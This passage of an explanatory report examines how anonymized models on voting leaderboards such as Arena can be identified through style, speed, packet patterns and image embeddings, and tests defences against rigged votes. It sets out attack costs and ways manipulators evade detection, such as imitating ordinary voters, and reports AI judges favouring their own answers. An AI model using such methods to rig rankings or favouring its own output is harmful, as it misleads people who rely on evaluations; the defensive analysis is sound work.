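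The results were so good that the organisers wondered whether the team had cheated. Lupas therefore gave the contestants a protein whose structure his own laboratory had tried and failed for ten years to work out. AlphaFold's prediction allowed the laboratory to interpret its old measurements within half an hour. This made cheating very unlikely, because there was no known structure to copy.

Recognising the team probably made little difference to the result, because CASP scores predictions mainly by how closely they match structures found by experiment. An arena's score consists entirely of people's preferences, so a judge who recognises an entry can change the result directly.

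### Is anyone rigging the votes?

Betting gives people outside the AI companies a motive to identify anonymized models or game the results. One prediction market let people bet on whether OpenAI would have the top-ranked model on Arena by June 30, 2026. Struct's *Will OpenAI have a #1 AI model by June 30?* lists $377,875 in trades by 1,068 traders while the market was still open, though any one person could have won much less than that total. The market had only $16,387 in liquidity, the money available to trade against, so a very large bet would have moved the price sharply.

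The market's rules would have made manipulation easier. OpenAI needed to hold the highest score only "for any amount of time", and a tie for first place was enough. A manipulator would not have had to keep a model on top after honest votes began to lower its score.

Changing who leads could take few extra votes if the top models had close scores. With the seven-point gap of November 2026, a new model in second place after 3,000 evenly matched battles would need about 62 extra wins to catch the leader, if Arena counted them all. An established model with 30,000 battles would need about 620.

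A motive and an opportunity to rig votes are not evidence that anyone did. Müller suspected that employees might be biased, but he didn't report any actual votes by them, and he considered deliberate manipulation unlikely because exposure would damage a company's reputation. The misleading rank of Meta's tailored version of Llama 4 Maverick is documented, but it didn't require dishonest votes.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* includes a January 2025 statement from Arena that it was "not aware of any attempts to adversarially manipulate the existing leaderboard". The researchers had told Arena about the leaderboard's vulnerability to manipulation in August 2024, so it had several months to look for signs of an attack. It also already had a system for detecting malicious users.

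The statement is useful evidence against a large, clumsy attack before 2025, such as thousands of identical prompts from one account, but much weaker evidence against careful manipulation. A vote for a recognised model looks the same as an honest vote whenever the model's answer is good, and a group of employees who each vote once a day may look like ordinary visitors. The statement also predates the 2026 betting market and Arena's commercial growth, both of which gave people more reason to manipulate the results.

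## Tests of ways to hide a model's identity

To keep models anonymous, a site can do more than leave out their names. It can filter or rewrite the answers, choose the prompts itself, deliver every model's answers in the same way, or select its voters. Researchers have tested some of these protections. Most make identification harder, but none of those tested reduced it to chance, and the ones that hide the most also change what people are judging.

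### Discarding votes when an answer names its model

Arena's name filter removes a vote from the ranking if an answer mentions a model's name, so asking "Who are you?" is nearly useless for changing a model's rank. The voter still learns which model answered, but can't use that in the next battle because it has two new models. The filter presumably also discards some honest votes, for example when a visitor asks for a comparison of chatbots.

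Huang, Nasr and colleagues note in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that people can evade the filter. The filter also leaves the style of the answers unchanged, and classifiers trained on ordinary answers can identify a model without seeing its name.

Some evaluations that use AI judges also edit the answers. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which compares AI tools for designing interactive stories, automatically removes traces of the model before an AI rater sees the output. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes removing formatting and stylistic markers "where possible". That qualification matters because Sun and colleagues' classifier was still right 95% of the time after they removed all formatting and punctuation.

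*WorkFactory* (2026) instructs its judge not to infer a model's identity from style, filenames, metadata or self-description, but the instruction doesn't remove those clues. In Ansari and colleagues' experiment, AI judges favoured their own answers without being told which were theirs.

### Rewriting the answers

A site could have another language model rewrite every answer before showing it, so that the final wording always comes from the same model. Sun and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o mini paraphrase the answers, translate them into Chinese or summarise them in one paragraph. They then trained a new classifier on each kind of rewritten text.

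| Treatment | Correct, out of five leading chat models | Correct, out of four small open models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8% | 96.3% |
| Paraphrase | 91.4% | 92.2% |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8% | 92.7% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% | 57.5% |
| Random guessing | 20% | 25% |

The researchers retrained the classifiers on rewritten answers, so these figures apply to an attacker who has such answers to learn from. A classifier trained on ordinary answers would probably do worse. But a determined voter could collect suitable examples on the site, which reveals the models' names after every vote.

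The signal survives rewriting because a faithful rewrite keeps an answer's points, their order and their level of detail. When Sun and colleagues had a language model describe the differences between models' answers, it described GPT-4o's as detailed and likely to open by setting the context, and Claude's as shorter and more direct.

Sun and colleagues' results don't quite establish their conclusion that meaning matters more than exact word choice for identifying a model. Their classifier was also right 89% of the time on answers with their words shuffled, which destroys much of the meaning, so word choice can be enough too. Translations may keep the original headings, lists and length, and formatting alone had given 73% accuracy. The summaries are better evidence, because a single paragraph has little room for formatting and accuracy was still more than twice the rate expected from guessing.

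Another approach, which doesn't require a second model, is to tell the models to write alike. Sun and colleagues added an instruction to each prompt and retested the four small open models. Accuracy was 93.0% when the models had to answer in one paragraph of at most 100 words, and 91.4% when they had to use plain text without lists or bold type. This is about as much protection as paraphrasing gives.

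Rewriting also changes what voters are comparing. Once GPT-4o mini has paraphrased both answers, the votes no longer measure how clearly or pleasantly the original models write. The rewriter could also introduce a mistake or fix one unnoticed, and a small change of wording can break computer code. Summarising, the only treatment that hid much, also removes most of the answer. A ranking of summaries would be of little use to a company choosing a chatbot, because its users will never see those summaries.

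Heavier rewriting can undo the benefit of lighter rewriting when the judge is an AI. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms made AI judges favour their own answers less, but that the favouritism returned when they neutralised the differences in style more completely. They suggest that judges can recognise and prefer their own work at several levels of meaning. Once two answers read alike, a judge has mainly their content to compare, and it may prefer its own answer because it agrees with what that answer says.

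### Taking the choice of prompt away from voters

If a site assigns the prompts, voters can't ask models for their names, for random numbers or for answers to LLMmap's eight questions. Assigning prompts also weakens word-count classifiers like those of Huang, Nasr and colleagues, which work well only on prompts prepared in advance.

A milder option is to let visitors write their own prompts but reject, or give less weight to, any prompt someone has already used. Huang, Nasr and colleagues propose this because an attacker would then have to pay about $2.20 to prepare a new prompt for every battle. At that price, the 206,000 interactions in their simulation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rise to first place would cost about $450,000, compared with about $440 to prepare the detectors without the rule. The researchers estimated these costs but did not test the rule.

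A detector that works on any prompt avoids most of this cost. Cho and Kim trained InterPol once per target model, and on new prompts it picked the target's response from a pair 89% to 100% of the time. An ordinary neural network was right 73% to 91% of the time in the same tests. Gemma 2 27B, given a few labelled examples and no extra training, was right 82% to 96% of the time on Arena prompts but only 62% to 68% of the time on Alpaca's machine-written instructions.

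Sun and colleagues made the task harder by changing the source of the prompts as well. They trained classifiers on answers from one of four collections and tested them on the other three. Two of the collections were real conversations between people and chatbots. Accuracy for four small open models was between 88% and 99%. Assigning prompts therefore stops the simplest attacks, but an attacker with a well-trained detector can still identify the models.

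Most image arenas already choose the prompts, but Naseh and colleagues could still identify the models because the site displays each prompt and an attacker can use it to make reference images. A voter in a text arena could likewise send the assigned prompt to the candidate models and train a classifier on their answers before voting. To prevent this, a site would need fresh prompts and a time limit too short for voters to collect the answers.

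### Altering the images

Naseh and colleagues also designed and tested a defence for image arenas. It changes each image's pixels slightly so that its embedding moves away from those of other images by the same model. The site would do the following:

1. Give the prompt to all the other models on the leaderboard and turn their images into embeddings.
2. Pick the image least similar to the one it wants to disguise. This is the decoy.
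3. Adjust the pixels in small steps to make the disguised image's embedding more like the decoy's and less like the original's. The quantity to minimise works out as (s_original − s_decoy) / τ, where each s is the disguised image's similarity to that image and τ is a constant.
4. After each step, limit the change to any pixel to a fixed maximum, ε.

The site doesn't know which encoder an attacker will use, so the program optimises the changes against several encoders at once. The table shows how well the attack worked after these changes, when the attacker had 22 models to choose from.

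| Maximum change, ε | Right model named | Right model among the top three |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90% | 97% |
| 2 | 75% | 85% |
| 4 | 54% | 77% |
| 8 | 46% | 64% |

At the strongest setting, the attacker identifies the correct model less than half the time, but still ten times as often as by guessing. The stronger settings also leave more visible marks on the images, which could affect the votes.

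An attacker might try to clean the image before identifying the model. Naseh and colleagues tested this at the weakest setting. Adding random noise lowered the attacker's accuracy from 75% to 69%, and enlarging the image with another AI model lowered it to 72%. The paper still warns that standard denoising can often reverse such defences. Its measurements suggest the opposite, but they cover only two methods and one setting. An attacker who knew about the defence could also adapt the identification method to it, which would be a harder test.

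The defence is also expensive, because the site needs an image from every model for each new prompt. A site with a fixed set of prompts could reuse the images.

Naseh and colleagues discussed but did not test limiting the arena to prompts on which the models are hard to tell apart. This would probably reduce identification, because accuracy was lower on such prompts in their data. But if the models' images look alike, voters also have less to compare. The researchers also mentioned logins and CAPTCHAs, which limit who can vote but don't make the models harder to recognise.

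### Clues outside the answer

Text that appears word by word also reveals how fast the model writes. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, tested how much someone could learn from the flow of data. They ran ten open models, with roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters each, on one server and sent each model 60 prompts 100 times. They recorded only the size, timing and direction of the encrypted packets, the small units in which data travels over a network. A classifier used these records to identify the model with 97.7% accuracy.

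The researchers then tested each clue separately on a smaller part of the data. A burst is an unbroken run of packets in one direction.

| Clue | Accuracy with this clue only | Accuracy with all the others |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts | 94.2% | 86.3% |
| Packet sizes | 87.8% | 95.8% |
| Timing | 66.5% | 95.7% |
| Total amount and direction of data | 30.2% | 96.3% |

Using all the clues, the classifier identified the model 95.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Hiding only the timing would not help, because the other clues carry the same information. Without the bursts, the classifier was still right 86% of the time. Accuracy fell from 98.5% with five candidate models to 92% with 20.

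Pouryousef and colleagues studied an observer watching a network connection, not a voter on an arena. An arena's server passes the answers on and may repackage them, which could remove some of these patterns. Commercial models also run on different companies' hardware, and the number of users varies with the time of day. These differences could make two models easier to tell apart by speed, but could also make one model's speed less consistent.

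The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, describes a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes. Showdown starts both answers at the same time, then adjusts the scores for the difference in loading time, much as style control adjusts for length and formatting. Users tended to prefer the slower answer, perhaps because they took the delay as a sign of careful thought. After this adjustment alone, Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking fell from second place to seventh.

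The adjustment removes the average advantage of being slow but leaves the delay visible, so a voter who recognises a model by its speed can still vote for it. A site could hide the difference in speed by holding both answers until the slower one is complete, but voters would wait longer and could still see how long the slower model took.

Software can also reveal a model. Token counts on OpenRouter were enough to link Pony Alpha to its developer's tokenizer. The filenames and hidden data in documents or spreadsheets that models produce may contain similar clues. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which compares AI systems' work with that of human experts, deals with this by putting every file through the same program, which extracts the content and makes images of the pages. The AI judge sees only the extracted content and the images.

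According to *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0*, watermarks in video and music are harder to deal with because there is no simple way to remove them. The benchmark therefore used two AI raters, Gemini and Qwen, and neither rated work from its own model family.

To close all these gaps, a platform would have to treat every model's output in the same way:

| Clue | What the platform would have to do |
|---|---|
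| Writing speed and pauses | Show both complete answers together, or release both at the same fixed pace |
| Packet sizes and bursts | Send all text in pieces of equal size |
| Token counts, error messages and settings | Keep them off the voter's computer |
| Filenames and hidden file data | Rename the files and copy only their content |
| Image size and compression | Convert every image to the same size and format |
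| Watermarks | Exclude judges that might be able to read them |

### Selected raters and sealed prompts

A leaderboard can also keep its prompts secret, so that outsiders cannot prepare for particular questions. It can also choose its raters, who may still recognise a model but are easier to hold to account than anonymous visitors.

Scale AI uses this approach for its SEAL leaderboards, which are separate from Showdown. *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024) describes private question sets and verified experts who assess the answers. The company claims that outsiders can't game these datasets. But a developer whose model runs on its own servers can see the questions as soon as the model receives them. Scale AI therefore lists a model only if its developer has not seen the prompts before. It now uses language models alongside human experts to scale up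 the grading.

Expert judgement is slow. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional work, experts compared unlabelled documents from their own occupation, and each comparison took more than an hour on average. At that rate, collecting the minimum of 1,000 votes that Arena requires for each model would take more than 1,000 hours. An automated grader was much cheaper and agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

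The larger drawback is that sealed prompts are less realistic, because the organisers choose the questions, whereas Arena's visitors ask about things they want to know. Paid raters may also have different tastes from the public. Huang, Nasr and colleagues cite earlier research in which workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, rated machine-written text very differently from the way schoolteachers did.

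Careful recruitment can produce a more representative group of raters than relying on volunteers. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people from 22 demographic groups in the United States and Britain and had them hold natural conversations with 28 models. But the participants talked to the models because the researchers had recruited them, not because they needed an answer.

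Showdown keeps more of the realism by letting users write their own prompts. Scale AI verifies the users, limits each to one account and doesn't share the votes with outsiders. It also waits at least 60 days before sharing similar data, so developers can't train on the latest prompts. Users with fewer than 20 battles account for 95% of all battles, which suggests a small group of enthusiasts doesn't dominate the results. Users still aren't a cross-section of the public, since 89% have been to college.

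However, Showdown's format makes the models easier to identify. Users choose a model to chat with, and the site occasionally offers to compare it with a random opponent. They therefore know one model's name and have just been reading its answers. The site hides which model wrote which answer, but users can work it out by noticing which one sounds like the rest of the conversation. Scale AI adjusts the scores for any general advantage of the model already in use, but this can't correct for users who recognise a particular model and favour it.

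### Checking whether the blind worked

Medical researchers can check whether a trial's blinding worked by asking participants to guess which treatment they received. In a trial that compares a drug with a dummy pill, each participant answers "drug", "dummy" or "don't know". If the blinding worked, the guesses should be no better than chance. Some trials ask more than once. In *Dual‐Wavelength Laser Therapy for Painful Diabetic Peripheral Neuropathy*, participants guessed in the third and seventh weeks whether their laser device was real, and gave their reasons.

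Bang's blinding index turns the guesses into a number, separately for each group:

index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all responses, including "don't know"

An index of 1 means that everyone guessed correctly, −1 that everyone guessed wrongly, and 0 that correct and wrong guesses cancel out. There is no single accepted cutoff for successful blinding. *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?* treats values between −0.2 and 0.2 as random guessing, while *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain’s extended triple-network* counts blinding as successful up to 0.3.

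An arena could do the same with two models. Suppose it shows 100 voters an answer from model A and another 100 an answer from model B, then asks which of the two models wrote it:

| Real source | Guessed A | Guessed B | Don't know | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 20 | 20 | (60 − 20) / 100 = 0.40 |
| Model B | 50 | 30 | 20 | (30 − 50) / 100 = −0.20 |

The two indices average 0.10, so voters recognised the models only slightly. A's answers alone make the blinding seem to have failed, but half of the voters who saw B's answer also guessed A, perhaps because A is more famous. If voters guessed A with the same probability whatever they were reading, the two indices would be equal and opposite, and their average would be zero. If B's index had also been 0.40, voters would clearly have been able to tell the two models apart.

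Patients who hope they received the real treatment produce the same pattern. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* criticises Bang's index for assuming that people who can't tell which treatment they received will choose each option equally often.

With more than two models, random guesses are right less than 50% of the time, so Bang's formula has to be adjusted. If voters must choose from k equally likely names and a share c of them are right, a comparable index is (c − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k). With ten names and 28% correct, the index is 0.18 / 0.90, or 0.20. With two names and no "don't know" option, it matches Bang's formula.

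The best time to ask voters to guess the model is after they vote and before the site reveals the names. Asking earlier would encourage them to think about the brand while judging. Voters may still guess a famous model simply because the answer was good, so it would help to ask for their reasons, as the laser trial did. The check measures only how well honest voters can recognise models, because a manipulator could answer "don't know" every time.

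No AI evaluation appears to have reported Bang's index, though a few have made simpler checks. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three evaluators compared ChatGPT's advice on medicines with that of physicians, without being given the writers' names. They could still reliably tell which answers came from the AI, so the blinding failed. In *The detectability paradox*, nine medical experts rated reports without knowing who wrote them and, in a separate test, classified reports as human- or machine-written. Both studies checked whether people could recognise AI writing, which is easier than recognising a particular model.

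*AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology* compared five language models. The researchers removed names, metadata and formatting, and none of the three cancer specialists who rated the answers reported recognising a model. This is weak evidence that the models' identities were hidden, because a rater may have suspected the right model without mentioning it. Requiring the raters to guess which model wrote each answer would have been more informative.

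Many evaluations don't report whether they used blinding. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* reviewed 142 studies and found that 41 described their ratings as blind, 20 were not blind, and 80 gave no information about blinding.

Arena's April 2026 policy requires anonymous labels for unreleased models but doesn't mention any check on whether voters recognise the models. A site with millions of votes could easily run such a check. If voters chose between two names, about 400 guesses per model would be enough to measure the index to within 0.1.

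## Tests of ways to limit identified votes

None of the tested methods hides a model's identity completely, so a site also needs protections that work when a voter knows which model wrote an answer. It can make dishonest votes harder to cast, try to find and remove them, or calculate the ranking so that they have less effect. These measures stop careless attacks, but a patient manipulator could get around most of the ones researchers have tested.

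### The cost of an attack

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate what an attack would cost:

cost = (N / m, rounded up) × a + N × c + d

N is the number of actions, which can be votes or interactions. An account can take m actions before it raises suspicion or the site blocks it. Each account costs a, each action costs c, and building the detector costs d.

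Without protections, one account is enough and actions cost almost nothing, so the manipulator pays only for the detector, or about $440.

A rule against reused prompts would raise c, the cost per interaction, to about $2.20. In the simulation, moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to fourth took 18,000 interactions. With the rule, that move would cost about 18,000 × $2.20 = $39,600, or 90 times as much as without it.

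A careful manipulator could pay much less. The $2.20 per prompt covers answers from 30 models, but the detector for one target trains on only 100 answers, half of them from the target. At the highest price in the paper, 100 answers cost about 26 cents, which lowers the total to about $4,600. The rule would also have to cover prompts from battles that ended without a vote. Otherwise the manipulator could repeat a prompt until the target appeared, and would need only 322 prompts, one for each vote. Even at $2.20 each, those prompts would cost about $700.

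A manipulator who used InterPol or a company's own server logs would avoid the charge altogether.

### Logins, rate limits and CAPTCHAs

Requiring a login makes accounts harder to get, because each one needs an email address, a social media profile or a phone number. Honest visitors usually have these already, so logging in adds little work for them. But Huang, Nasr and colleagues warn that people may use the site differently when they are not anonymous. For example, someone who has to log in might not ask about a medical problem, and the ranking would then reflect a narrower range of questions.

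A rate limit lowers m, so the manipulator needs more accounts. The researchers suggest basing the limit on how much honest visitors use the site, for example the median. About half of honest visitors use the site more than the median, so a limit that strict would affect many of them.

A daily limit is also weaker than the formula implies, because the same accounts can be used again the next day. Suppose a site allows 50 interactions per account per day and accounts cost $1 each. Completing 18,000 interactions in one day would take 360 accounts and cost $360, but spreading them over 30 days would take only 12 accounts and cost $12.

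A CAPTCHA is a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Requiring one for every vote or interaction raises c, but manipulators can pay services to solve CAPTCHAs. At an assumed price of $2 per thousand, 18,000 of them would add only $36.

These measures work best against one person running a script. Huang, Nasr and colleagues concede that a well-funded manipulator is almost impossible to stop, because it could hire many people to vote. A company's own employees would be even harder to stop, since each could log in with a real account.

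### Looking for unusual voters

A site can also examine how each person votes. Huang, Nasr and colleagues use a likelihood test, which measures how surprising a person's votes would be if that person were an ordinary visitor. The site estimates from past votes the probability p that an ordinary visitor would have cast each vote, then combines the probabilities:

T = −2 × ln(p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n)

T is higher when the votes are less likely. The site then simulates many honest voters and calculates T for each. If fewer than 1% of them have a T at least as high as the real person's, the test flags that person as suspicious.

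Suppose someone votes in ten battles, and in each one 60% of ordinary visitors prefer the stronger model. T is 10.2 if the person always picks the stronger model and 18.3 if they always pick the weaker one. About 0.2% of honest voters would pick the weaker model at least nine times, so the test flags anyone who does. About 1.2% would pick it at least eight times, so someone who picks it exactly eight times narrowly passes.

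The test needs a fair number of votes from each person. With only four such battles, 2.6% of honest voters would pick the weaker model every time, which is above the test's 1% limit on false flags, so it couldn't flag anyone. People in the researchers' data cast only about 3.5 votes each, and a manipulator with many accounts could keep each one close to that average. The test would also wrongly flag up to 1% of honest voters, or nearly 4,800 people in that dataset.

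In the experiment, the test could identify a manipulator who always voted for the target and chose at random in other battles. It failed when the manipulator used the public ranking to imitate ordinary voters there. The ranking shows how likely visitors are to prefer each model, so the manipulator can vote for each one about as often as they would. With 129 equally common models, only about three battles in 200 include the target. The other 197 votes look normal, and many honest people might also have voted for the target in those three.

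Min and colleagues found that this disguise didn't reduce the gain. In one of their simulations, manipulators started 20,000 battles while other users cast 20,000 votes. The target models rose five places on average, whether the manipulators imitated ordinary voters in the other battles or left those battles without voting.

The likelihood test also detected the version of their attack in which the manipulator votes in every battle and recalculates the scores each time. But when the manipulator cast about 20% of the votes normally, the detection rate fell to 20%, while the gain in rank shrank by less than 15%. The version that relies only on public scores was hard to detect even without these normal votes.

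A simpler check is to look for repetition, since someone who votes only when the target appears will skip voting in many battles in a row. Min and colleagues simulated a site that counts "no vote" as a choice and ignores a person's next 200 votes after 100 identical choices in a row. This removed 80% of the attack's gain and would hardly affect honest visitors. But the manipulator can avoid it by occasionally voting in other battles.

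Fleisig and colleagues suggest, but did not test, checking whether someone's votes always help the same model. An honest person's votes should help a given model in some battles and hurt it in others. This check targets manipulation more directly than a test for unusual votes in general, but the researchers acknowledge that it would miss people who manipulate only some of their votes or spread them across a group.

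They also recommend stopping people from viewing many battles without voting. This would make it harder to wait for the target model, but a manipulator could vote like an ordinary visitor until it appeared. Doing so had no downside for the manipulator in Min and colleagues' simulation. The limit could also lead honest visitors who have no preference to vote carelessly.

### Publishing a slightly altered ranking

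Manipulators can imitate ordinary voters because the public ranking accurately predicts how those voters will vote. Huang, Nasr and colleagues therefore propose adding random noise to the scores before publishing them. A manipulator who follows the published scores would then reproduce their errors, unlike honest visitors, who vote according to their own preferences.

The site knows both sets of scores, so it can compare two explanations for a person's votes:

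ratio = probability of the votes under the altered scores / probability of the votes under the true scores

A high ratio suggests that the person is copying the altered ranking. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other test catches more copyists at the same rate of false alarms if both sets of probabilities are correct.

Suppose model A is truly 50 points ahead of model B, but the site publishes scores that put B 50 points ahead. Honest voters prefer A 57% of the time, while a copyist, who follows the published scores, votes for A 43% of the time. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely a voter's choices are if the voter is a copyist than if the voter is honest. Each vote for B multiplies this ratio by 1.33, and each vote for A multiplies it by 0.75. A copyist needs about 110 votes on this pair, on average, to reach a ratio of 100.

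That example changes the gap between the models by 100 points. If the site changed the gap by only ten points, a copyist could cast about 11,000 votes before reaching the same ratio. To catch someone within 300 votes, the site would have to change the gaps by about 60 points. In November 2026, Arena's top 15 models were within 34 points of each other, so changes that large would scramble the top of the table, which people care about most.

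In the simulation, too, more noise made manipulators easier to detect but moved models further from their true places in the published ranking.

The researchers suggest giving each user a different altered ranking, but a manipulator could average versions collected from several accounts. Averaging 100 independent versions would reduce the error to a tenth of that in a single version. Altered scores would also conflict with Arena's promise of transparency. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, says anyone can audit the leaderboard with its published code and data.

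### Discarding unlikely votes

A site can also judge each vote without knowing who cast it, which avoids the problem of manipulators with many accounts. Min and colleagues tested a filter that discards a vote if the losing model's chance of winning, calculated from existing scores, was above a set limit. With a limit of 70%, the filter discards every vote for a model that was more than about 147 points behind its opponent.

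At this limit, manipulators who voted in every battle still raised their target models by six or seven places on average, compared with about ten without the filter. Those who voted only for their targets raised them by three places instead of five. With a limit of 90%, the filter made almost no difference. The filter can't stop manipulation in close battles, because either result is plausible.

The filter would also distort honest results. A model rated 150 points above another should still lose about 30% of their battles. The filter would discard all the losses and keep the wins, so new votes could only widen the gap. If a new model's first score was much too low, the filter might discard the wins that would correct it.

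In the test by Huang, Shen and colleagues, two votes decided first place. Both were upsets of the kind that the filter discards, so the filter's exact limit could decide which model comes first.

### Style control

LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran Arena, began style control with four features: length, headers, bold text and lists. The method adds them to the regression that produces the scores:

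ln(P / (1 − P)) = (strength of A − strength of B) + b_1 × (difference in length) + b_2 × (difference in headers) + …

P is the chance that A wins, and the strengths are on a logarithmic scale. The regression estimates the strengths and the coefficients b_1, b_2 and so on from the same votes. If longer answers tend to win whichever models wrote them, b_1 becomes positive and accounts for part of those wins, so models that write long answers get less credit for those wins.

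LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and emotional tone to style control. Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.238, and all the others were within 0.043 of zero. On the usual logistic scale, this means that one extra unit of length raises an even chance of winning to 56%. After the adjustment, Grok-3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Style control can therefore reduce the advantage of a model that a company has tuned to please voters, as Meta did.

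Controlling for style does little against someone who votes for a recognised model, because those votes don't depend on style. If a manipulator supports a model whether its answers are long or short, the regression attributes most of that support to the model's strength.

Min and colleagues tested this by adjusting the ranking in their 25-model simulation for length only. Their four targets gained about four places on average, roughly the same as without the adjustment. But the effect varied widely between models. Vicuna 7B's gain rose from six or seven places to about ten, while the average gain of the other three fell from about three to about two.

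They also point out that manipulators could choose prompts that produce answers of similar length. Length then can't explain the result, so the regression attributes the whole vote to the models' strengths.

Style control isn't suitable for every leaderboard either. In August 2025, Arena stopped using it by default on its search leaderboard because style affected votes differently there.

Arena used the same technique in May 2026 to correct a bias that may come from recognising models. It had been turning 10% of direct chats, in which users choose a model, into anonymous battles between two random models. In these battles, models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model the user had been chatting with. Users may have recognised the style or been used to it, but a model may also be better at continuing a conversation that a related model started. To remove the average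 advantage, whatever its cause, Arena added a variable to its regression. A person who favours one company much more strongly than the average user can still affect the scores.

### Making copied models less useful

Some attackers submit extra models to the leaderboard instead of extra votes. The simplest defence that Fleisig and colleagues propose is to stop people from submitting many similar models at once. They also tested a different ranking rule based on a variant of the Borda count that gives one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on.

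In the earlier Borda example, adding C let A beat B by 14 points to 12. Under the variant, B still wins by 7.33 points to 7. A gets four points from its own four supporters and three from B's six supporters, who rank it second. B gets six points from its own supporters and 1.33 from A's, who rank it last. Two copies of C would produce a tie, and three would make A win.

Real elections provide some evidence that this helps. Kiribati has used the ordinary Borda count, and Nauru has used the variant. According to political scientists cited by Fleisig and colleagues, people in both countries have tried to exploit their voting systems, but with much less success in Nauru.

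To apply the idea to an arena, Fleisig and colleagues first rank the models by how many others they beat head to head. A win by the model in place r then gets a weight of

w = (1 − β) + β / r

If β is 0, all wins count equally, as they do now. If β is 0.75, a win by the first-placed model counts fully and a win by the tenth-placed model counts as 0.325 of a win. The table shows the effect of β on an attack that adds ten copies of the most helpful model. It also gives Kendall's tau, which measures how similar the new ranking is to the ordinary one and is 1 when the order is the same.

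| β | Average gain, places | Largest gain, places | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.74 | 15 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2.74 | 14 | 0.993 |
| 0.5 | 2.63 | 10 | 0.974 |
| 0.75 | 2.81 | 8 | 0.946 |
| 1 | 4.39 | 12 | 0.852 |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer a β of 0.75, which nearly halves the largest gain but slightly raises the average gain. A β of 0.5 may be the better choice, because it lowers both gains and changes the ranking less. Of the 1,485 pairs among 55 models, about 19 change order at a β of 0.5 (tau = 0.974), compared with about 40 at 0.75 (tau = 0.946).

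These changes are a real drawback, because the rule favors strong models over weak ones. If the models in first and 30th place split their battles against each other evenly, the first-place model's wins count nearly four times as much as the other model's when β is 0.75. The rule should also weaken attacks that make a strong rival lose to a weak model, but Fleisig and colleagues left that for future work.

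### Asking developers to rank their own models

*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* studies developers who submit copies of their own model. Each copy collects its own votes, which gives the developer another chance to rank high by luck. The copy also competes with the original, which may help or hurt the original's ranking, but the paper proves that this effect is small when each pair of models has many votes.

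The proposed solution, You-Rank-We-Rank, requires developers to rank their own models from best to worst. The site then calculates scores from the votes as usual. If a developer's ranking contradicts the scores, the site gives the models involved the lowest of their scores.

In the earlier example, two identical models each scored 1206 or 1194 by chance, and the better score averaged 1203. Under the rule, the developer has to name one copy as the better one before seeing the scores:

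| Copy named as better | Other copy | Best final score |
|---|---|---|
| 1206 | 1206 | 1206 |
| 1206 | 1194 | 1206 |
| 1194 | 1206 | 1194 |
| 1194 | 1194 | 1194 |

The average is now 1200, so the second copy no longer helps. In the third case, the other copy's lucky score contradicts the developer's ranking, and both copies get 1194. Giving them the average of their scores instead would leave a gain of 1.5 points.

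The paper proves that a developer can gain only a little by doing anything other than submitting each distinct model once. The upper limit on the gain shrinks with the square root of the number of votes per pair, so quadrupling the votes halves it. In simulations based on Arena data, the rule made copying nearly useless. It also made the overall ranking more accurate, even when developers misranked their own models.

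The proof assumes that developers release every model they submit. A company could still test variants privately and submit only the best, if the site allowed it. The proof also assumes that all voters share the same preferences, so it doesn't cover attacks that copy other companies' models to exploit disagreements among voters.

The rule could make some identified votes more powerful. Suppose a company ranks model X above model Y, and X scores 1500 while Y scores 1495. If a rival's votes push X down to 1490, the rule also lowers Y to 1490. The paper does not study this kind of attack.

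### Weakening chosen prompts

A manipulator who submits only prompts that the target model handles well can vote honestly, so checks on voters are unlikely to help. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight. A large number of Hungarian prompts would then affect only the Hungarian part of the score.

Equal weights create a new weakness, though, because a small group counts as much as a large one. If a site weighted 40 languages equally and one had only 20 battles, those 20 would determine a fortieth of the score, and a manipulator could dominate that group with very few votes. Weighting each language by its usual share of honest prompts would avoid this, but manipulators could still target categories that the site doesn't separate.

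Fleisig and colleagues also describe a version of the Bradley-Terry model that needs no fixed groups. For each answer in a battle, it calculates a score by adding up the strengths of all the models in the dataset, counting a model more if it gave similar answers to similar prompts:

score of answer x = sum over all recorded answers z of (strength of the model that wrote z) × (similarity of x and z)

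An answer's chance of winning is its score divided by the sum of both answers' scores, as in the ordinary model. If a manipulator adds many similar battles, the answers in them contribute to one another's scores, so each new battle should have less effect than the one before. The manipulator would need wins on many different kinds of prompt to move a model far.

This method is so far only theoretical, and calculating the similarities could take a lot of computation. Two models that give nearly the same answer would get nearly the same score for it, so the scores might not reflect small differences in quality that voters noticed.

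### What Arena uses

Arena already uses several of these protections. The table combines the January 2025 account by Huang, Nasr and colleagues with entries from Arena's changelog:

| Date | Protection |
|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Bot protection, rate limits and detection of malicious users |
| January 2025 | Logins and reCAPTCHA, a type of CAPTCHA, in preparation |
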